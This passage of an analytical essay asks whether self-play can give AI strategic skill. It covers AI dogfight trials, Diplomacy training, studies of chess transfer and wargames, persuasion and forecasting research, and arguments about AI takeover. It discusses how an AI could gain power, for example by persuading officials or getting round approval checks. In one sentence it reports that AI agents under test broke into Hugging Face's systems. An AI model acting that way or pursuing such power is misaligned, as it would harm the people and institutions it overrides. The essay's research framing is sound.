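An untrained agent almost never points its aircraft's nose at the target, so it learns very little from the built-in reward. Pope and colleagues added rewards based on expert knowledge, trained three policies for different phases of a fight, and then trained a fourth to choose between them. Heron relied more on practice. According to The Decoder, it used reinforcement learning alone, in a variant of self-play inspired by AlphaStar, with over 100 agents that had different goals and network designs.

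Heron's vice president said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the agent had 31 years of flight training. Aviation Week mentions at least 4 billion training examples, or at least one every quarter of a second over those 31 years, so the examples were probably single decisions rather than whole fights. Even so, 31 years is enough for more than three million dogfights of the maximum length.

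The agent won by turning hard at the start and taking difficult shots with extremely precise aim. The simulation suited this tactic because the agent always knew exactly where its opponent was. DARPA's programme manager praised the result but added that it came from a "limited environment".

### What has actually flown

The US Air Force then put AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Sweden's Saab has tested an AI agent in its Gripen E fighter.

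| Aircraft and date | Opponent | What the agent did | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2023 | F-16s with human pilots | Flew close-range dogfights | Classified |
| X-62A, May 2024 | F-16 whose pilot had 2,000–3,000 hours | Flew 10–12 close-range situations | "Roughly an even fight" |
| Gripen E, June 2025 | Gripen D with a human pilot | Manoeuvred at long range and signalled when to fire simulated weapons | No score |
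| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 training jet, as a target | Steered into attack positions using a live infrared sensor | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the 2023 dogfights as the first of their kind. Officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* said that the agents had taught themselves in "billions" of simulations and that the safety pilots never had to take over. The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulator had no rule against breaking the aircraft, and the developers added structural limits before the flights.

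Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was aboard for the May 2024 flight and called it an "even fight," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This is one official's impression of a single flight, and the agents and pilots differed from those in the simulated matches, but it suggests that much of the agents' advantage disappeared in the air.

Getting the agents into the air took a lot of extra work. The team changed over 100,000 lines of software in less than a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The chief test pilot said that before flying, "it's all guesswork", and Fortune (2024) reported that the team fed flight data back into the simulator so the agents could learn from it.

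Saab and the German company Helsing made larger claims about Helsing's agent, Centaur. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights, only the third of which involved a crewed opponent. Saab varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off data from outside the aircraft. Helsing's Antoine Bordes said the agent had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours, but that experience was simulated. A Saab executive predicted that human pilots would soon struggle to win, but TWZ reports no score to support this. The sources also differ on how much Centaur did itself. TWZ writes that it carried out the manoeuvres, while Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) writes that a pilot followed its commands.

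The April 2026 flights removed one of AlphaDogfight's simplifications. Earlier tests usually fed the agent simulated sensor data, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, but this time it used noisy readings from a real infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes these flights as intercepts, not fights, so they show that the agent can approach a real aircraft but are little evidence that it can beat one that fights back.

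In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had also flown a converted standard F-16. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026), and the next step is combat beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in real warfare.

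### Why dogfights are a favourable case

Engineers know the physics of an F-16 well enough to simulate it accurately. When the simulator left out the aircraft's structural limits, they already knew what those were. The aim of a fight is also clear. Each fight lasts only minutes, so an agent can practise millions of times and engineers soon find errors in test flights. What the opponent is thinking matters relatively little, because an aircraft can turn only so tightly whatever its pilot believes.

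These advantages weaken as the contest grows. At long range, a pilot has to guess what the other side's sensors have detected. With several aircraft on each side, coordination starts to matter. Whether to shoot may depend on how another government would respond, and flight data can't correct errors in how a simulator models that response.

Even for dogfights, the evidence is incomplete. The human pilots were colleagues flying under safety rules, and nobody has published a test in which pilots had months to look for an agent's weaknesses. KataGo's weakness in handling rings of stones took years to find.

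### From Diplomacy to customer support

*We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) makes a more surprising claim. Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, and he reports that its performance on other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle, improved by over 10%. It also did better on Tau2, which tests how AI agents handle customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as monitoring equipment.

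Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* explains that Every incubated Good Start Labs, which makes game-based training data for AI developers. Duffy's article also appeared on Every. Its text gives no figures for the customer-support and industrial gains. The caption of Duffy's graph refers to "certain benchmarks unrelated to gameplay", so it is unclear how many others showed no gain. He doesn't mention repeated runs or a control model that trained for as long on something else.

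Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a published model in more detail. Good Start Labs doesn't state that this is the model in the article, but it started from the same base model and was trained in December 2025, two months before the article appeared. The model always played France against six unchanging copies of Grok-4-fast, so this was not self-play. Training stopped after 3,184 games and 25 of the 240 planned updates. France's average number of supply centres rose from 3.9 to 4.9, while a win requires 18. Good Start Labs says it ran no separate evaluation.

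The reported gains may have another explanation. The model played using 12 software tools, such as one for sending messages and one for submitting orders, and lost reward for badly formatted tool calls. It therefore practised finishing long tasks with tools, which a customer-support agent also has to do. This practice might have helped even if the model had learned nothing about strategy.

No independent team appears to have repeated the test. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) analyses Good Start Labs' training runs from outside, but it covers changes in the model's behaviour, including role-playing, degenerate text and switches between languages. The closest published comparison is *Playpen* (2025), which trained models on dialogue games. Imitation learning improved play on new instances of the games but harmed other skills, while reinforcement learning brought more balanced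 gains without that harm. Some benefit beyond the game is therefore plausible, as with the mathematics gains from text games, but Duffy's report can't show that it came from learning strategy.

### What chess teaches children

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades. They call it far transfer when practising one skill improves a very different one. Duffy quotes a colleague who says StarCraft taught him to cook. We can't tell from such memories how much came from the game and how much from the kind of person who chooses to play it. *Your move* makes this point about chess players, who are on average more intelligent than the general population.

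Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies in which 2,788 young people learned chess and 2,433 did not. The chess groups scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on cognitive and academic tests, enough to lift an average pupil above about 63% of the comparison group. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports that the gain was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy.

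But most of these studies lacked an active control group, meaning pupils who spend the same time on another new and engaging activity. Without one, researchers can't tell whether pupils improved because of the training or because they got extra attention, enjoyed a change or expected to do better. Sala and Gobet's *Does Far Transfer Exist?* compared research on chess, music and memory training. Overall effects were small to moderate in all three fields, but better-designed studies, such as those with active control groups, found smaller ones.

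Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 233 pupils learned chess for 25 hours, learned checkers, or had ordinary lessons. In the second, with 52 pupils, Go replaced checkers. Neither experiment found a significant difference in mathematical problem-solving. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* concludes that any gains in mathematics appear in the short term but not the long term.

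This result may not hold for machines, which can practise far more than 25 hours and learn differently from children. But it shows that an untrained comparison group can make a game look more educational than it is. The Diplomacy report has the same weakness, because its trained model was apparently compared only with the same model before training.

### The Naval War College and the Pacific war

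The most famous example of wargames preparing people for a real war comes from the US Naval War College. Between the world wars, its students fought more than a hundred simulated campaigns against Japan, moving miniature ships across a floor while umpires calculated damage from tables. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied there and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks.

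The games did prepare officers for some important parts of the real war. Early plans had the fleet sail straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In the games, it tended to arrive short of fuel, with damaged ships and nowhere to repair them. Officers came to expect a long war in which the Navy would advance from island to island and build bases on the way. They also learned that an aircraft carrier does the most damage if it launches many planes at once.

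Besides missing the kamikaze, the games gave little attention to a submarine campaign against Japan's merchant ships, which later did much to cripple its economy. The College's tables also couldn't reflect the true range of Japan's best torpedoes, because American officers didn't know it. Those torpedoes inflicted heavy losses on the US Navy in night battles off Guadalcanal in 1942.

The games worked best for problems of distance, fuel and repair, which an umpire can calculate. The players didn't expect anyone to choose kamikaze attacks. A classmate trained in the same navy usually commanded the Japanese side, so the games had a weakness similar to that of self-play.

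This is weak evidence that skill would carry over for machines. The officers had spent years at sea and knew a great deal about ships, weather and people before they played, and the Navy could use exercises with real fleets to correct what the games got wrong. Nearly all senior commanders had attended the College, so historians can't compare them with a similar group that had not. And because students played so many games in so many ways, almost any event would have resembled one of them. Nimitz's remark shows that the games covered most of what happened, but not that they predicted which events would occur.

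A language model is more like these officers than AlphaGo Zero is, since it also starts the game with broad knowledge. But researchers can't repeat this test on a language model, because its training data already includes how the Pacific war ended.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A better test would use a new contest with open-ended moves and a result that anyone can count. For example, four parties could have a week to divide $4,000 by majority vote. They could say anything, form coalitions, offer favours unrelated to the money, or agree to change the voting rule. A language model would play for one party, and the other three would be people who keep what they win.

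The test would compare three versions of the same model:

- The first has no extra training.
- The second has trained by self-play on simulated political conflicts. Its developers have never seen the rules of the test or any records of people playing it.
- The third has spent the same amount of computation on long tasks without opponents, such as repairing software. It is the equivalent of the children who learned checkers.

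The people would play many times over several months, read transcripts of earlier games and share advice, without knowing which version of the model they faced. This would give them a fair chance to find its weaknesses. Before the first game, the researchers would publish the number of games, the planned analysis and the outcome they would measure, such as how often the model gets more than an even share of the money.

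| Result for the version trained on simulated conflicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Beats the untrained version but not the one trained on other tasks | Practice at long tasks helped, but practice at conflict did not |
| Beats both at first, then loses its lead | It learned tricks that people can counter |
| Beats both throughout | Strategic skill carried over to this contest |
| Does no better than either | The simulation taught nothing useful here |

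If one version wins 50% of its games and another wins 60%, researchers need nearly 400 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wongkamjan and colleagues' two dozen or so Diplomacy games between people and Cicero took over 200 hours of human play. At that rate, testing three versions would take almost 1,200 games and about 10,000 hours. Paying players $30 an hour would cost $300,000. Prize money could add several million dollars unless the researchers used smaller prizes. Even with the larger prizes, the experiment would cost far less than Millennium Challenge 2002 did.

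Even a clear success would be evidence only about small groups and modest sums of money. The researchers could then repeat the comparison in a wargame between professional military staffs, with human umpires who don't know which model is advising which side.

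## What this implies about dangerous AI

Some people who fear that an AI system could take control from humanity expect it to win through better strategy. The limits of self-play suggest a sceptical reply:

1. To take control against human resistance, an AI system would have to be much better at strategy than people are.
2. A system can get that good only by practising in a great many contests with clear results.
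3. Real wars, crises and political struggles are too few to practise on.
4. Self-play can't make up the shortage, because nobody can write a simulator that reacts as people would.

If all four claims are true, no AI system will outmanoeuvre humanity any time soon. The evidence on simulated crises mostly supports the claim about self-play, at least for conflicts that depend on what people believe and want. Dogfights, which depend mainly on physics, are an exception. The other three claims are easier to dispute.

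### Why strategy may be unlike chess

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), defend a similar conclusion. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI system with long-term goals. But they argue that its opponents would be people who use AI tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage.

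One reason is that skill helps less as plans get longer. Forecasts become less accurate further into the future, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are like the weather in this respect, because they involve many agents who are hard to predict. If so, a plan that depends on a long tree of moves and countermoves stops matching reality after a few moves.

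They support this with test scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

These scores are weak evidence. They reflect who becomes a leader, which also depends on ambition and connections, and we can infer little from them about how well a far more able leader would do. Scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for heads of firms with 10–24 employees to 0.85 for heads of the largest firms. A reader also objected, in a comment on the essay, that sceptics have to rule out every strategy that would give an AI system a large advantage, while the system needs to find only one.

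Forecasting research provides a better test. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Accuracy still fell as forecasts reached further ahead, as Barak and Edelman would expect, but more skill extended the useful range.

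Their other reason concerns training. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a run, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, where it can no longer succeed. The share of runs that avoid every dead end is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in a run | Runs that survive, 1% chance per step | Runs that survive, 0.1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
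| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 0.005% |

If a system has a 1% chance of failing at each step, only about one 1,000-step run in 23,000 would succeed and give it an example of success to learn from. Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position, which nobody can do in the real world.

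But the second column of results shows that the system's starting skill matters a lot. A system that makes fatal mistakes a tenth as often can learn from runs ten times as long. A language model that has read how people handle such situations starts with an advantage over a system that moves at random.

Contests also provide a training signal that solitary tasks lack, because when one side of a zero-sum game ruins its position, the other side wins. This signal weakens mainly when nearly every game ends the same way, as in the stalled text games.

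Another remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. AlphaGo Zero also estimated the winner during a game, but it learned to do so from millions of finished games. Nobody has such a record for political struggles, so a value function would give earlier feedback but wouldn't solve the shortage of real results.

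In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading picture of what superior intelligence could do. Machines beat people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, and few real tasks do. In most other tasks, they expect people to be close to the limit already, because part of the outcome is random and no amount of thinking can predict it ("irreducible error").

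Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so questions about war remain open even if both predictions hold.

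*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a system needs a second person's approval to move money, becoming smarter doesn't remove that requirement, though the system might get better at obtaining approval.

### Why self-play might teach it anyway

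In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop. One is strategizing, the ability to plan for distant goals. Others include hacking, social manipulation and improving AI systems. Bostrom argues that a system good enough at improving AI could use that ability to gain the rest, so it might not need to practice strategy first. Barak and Edelman reply that if progress comes mainly from more computing power, a system can't improve itself very far by rewriting its software.

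Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, cites AlphaZero in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) as evidence that AI need not stop at the human level or progress slowly enough for people to react. He notes that it surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, without studying human games.

The example is good evidence about speed, since it shows that human knowledge doesn't limit a system that has exact rules and a definite winner. It doesn't show that politics has either. Yudkowsky also expects a much smarter system to learn more from the same evidence, so his wider argument doesn't depend on self-play. Such a system might learn more from a few hundred recorded crises than historians have, but self-play experiments can't show how much more.

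Sutskever told Patel that self-play had interested him because it can create models with computing power and no data. He now considers it "too narrow", since it is good only for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing". That narrowness is a drawback for a company that wants a model to be good at everything, but these are the skills that matter most to someone worried about a machine that outmanoeuvres people.

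However, Sutskever gave no evidence that self-play teaches these skills, only the general idea, and results with language models are mixed. In the book-and-hat negotiations, self-play mainly taught a model to follow the rules. Sutskever also says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is a reason to doubt that skills from self-play would transfer easily. He compares the models with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A student who practised for 100 hours and did nearly as well would probably have the better career. A model trained on millions of simulated crises might likewise be excellent at the simulation and less good at anything else.

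### Skill that came from human text

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who argued, negotiated and planned, and they pick up some of that skill without any self-play. It now looks doubtful that strategic skill comes only from practice in many contests.

The strongest evidence concerns persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a persuader. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and participants weren't told which. The researchers used ordinary commercial models and simply instructed them to persuade by giving information. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They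 helped choose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
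| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote more and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims.

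So models with no special training for this test argued about as well as champions, message for message, and their remaining advantage came from writing faster. That is a real problem for the sceptical argument, although writing more doesn't mean seeing further ahead.

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more. The effects faded in both experiments. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and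 a half months.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting as falsified or soon to be. The claim about persuasion goes further than the evidence. Their prediction concerned people acting against their own interest, and they had already dismissed tests in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Giving up a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence. An AI system seeking power would have to get officials or soldiers to take serious risks, probably for months, while others argued the opposite, and nobody has tested whether an AI can do that.

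### Forecasting as a part of strategy

AI has also caught up in forecasting, which every long-term plan depends on. The forecasting platform Metaculus combined the best AI programs into one team and ten professional forecasters into another, and compared the teams on 99 questions about events in early 2026. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual program, so much of the AI team's strength came from combining several.

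In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems matched top human forecasters on its own set of questions. In September, AI programs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times.

The gains in AI forecasting did not come from self-play. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, plus a program that guides it through a long research process. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the gains mostly to research capacity. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results" because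 they are looser comparisons than head-to-head tests.

Parity is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and is roughly what we would see if trained humans were already close to the limit. If the programs level off over the next year or two at about the score of a good human team, that would support the idea of irreducible error. If they pull clearly ahead, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

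But most tournament questions ask whether something will happen, while a strategist needs to predict the effects of possible actions. A government in a crisis wants to know what would happen if it mobilised its army, compared with what would happen if it didn't. Past cases can mislead it. States that mobilise go to war more often, but partly because they mobilise when war is already likely.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" than on ordinary questions. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best humans. To study cause and effect directly, the institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision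 and play on as many times as they like.

Such a comparison is impossible with history, but results from Freeciv may not hold in the real world. The institute's experts hope that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts is similar in both, which is plausible but unproven.

There is even less evidence that models can decide which questions are worth asking, which is a large part of choosing what game to play. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told reporters that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Shevlane is describing his own company's field, and the article reports no test of whether the questions are good.

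### Practice on real people

There are too few real wars to practise on, but people haggle, sue one another, bid for contracts and campaign for votes millions of times a year. An AI system that takes part in such contests could learn from the results without needing a simulator.

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI models will learn much on the job. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year (a token is a word or part of a word), while future models will train on about a trillion, or about 500,000 years' worth. (Their essay says 5 million years, which seems to be an error.) They conclude that training will determine most of a model's fundamental abilities before anyone uses it.

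The estimate is less reassuring if a model works in many places at once. Half a million copies would together take in a trillion tokens in a year. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that copies doing different jobs could pool what they learn, which human workers can't do. Sutskever expects a future system to go through a period of trial and error after release, like a bright teenager starting work. But the number of attempts with a known result matters more than the amount of text.

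Such results already exist in large numbers for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of almost 19,000 conversations. They published most of their data but only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model. A campaign or sales company with millions of conversations could build its own larger collection and send different messages to similar people to find out which work better.

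Developers of AI forecasters use a different substitute for simulation. They give a model only the information available before a past event and have it predict the outcome, then adjust its instructions, wipe its memory and run it again. This works because the forecast doesn't change the event. A strategist's choices do change events, so replaying the past can teach a model to predict what governments do but gives it much less practice at influencing them.

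Learning from real contests works best when they repeat often and finish quickly. A fundraiser finds out within minutes whether an appeal worked, but a government may wait years to learn whether a concession brought peace, and by then many other things have changed. Whether skill from thousands of small contests would help in one large conflict is an open question, and the evidence on transfer between tasks gives some reason for doubt.

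### Harm without better strategy

The sceptical argument also assumes that an AI system would have to outplay humanity to do great harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took technical skill but no mastery of politics or war. Barak and Edelman themselves class hacking among the short-term skills at which AI will excel. They answer that defenders will have the same tools and could, for example, use them to write software that can be mathematically proved secure. Whether that happens in time depends on how quickly hospitals, power companies and governments replace the software they now use.

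People could also hand over control without anyone outmanoeuvring them. If one company or army lets AI make decisions faster than people can check them, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such races an old problem that regulation can handle industry by industry, and they cite aviation and self-driving cars, where careless companies have lost out. But they exclude military AI from this argument, and no regulator has authority over a rival army.

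This objection has limits. A single break-in falls far short of control over a country. Anyone who wanted to keep power would need to anticipate opponents who adapt over months or years. Superior strategy may therefore be necessary for a lasting takeover, even if it isn't for a disaster.

### The version that survives

AI could become dangerous even without a training ground for strategy, contrary to the broad version of the sceptical argument. Models already argue as well as champion debaters and forecast about as well as professionals without any self-play at strategy, and some serious harms don't require strategic superiority.

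AlphaZero's rapid rise at Go is poor evidence that an AI system could improve as quickly at politics or war by playing against itself. In those contests, improvement probably has to come from human writing, wider research and feedback from real people, and that feedback arrives only as fast as real contests finish. If so, an AI system's skill at large conflicts should grow more gradually than AlphaZero's skill at Go did, which would give people a better chance to notice it.

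This argument applies only to learning strategic conflict through self-play. It gives no reason to expect slow progress in hacking or weapons design, where a computer or a laboratory can check each attempt. It would also be much weaker if someone built a model that predicted how people respond to moves they have never faced, and tested it on people who were trying to surprise it. An AI that trained by self-play against that model would have something to learn from besides its own mistakes.
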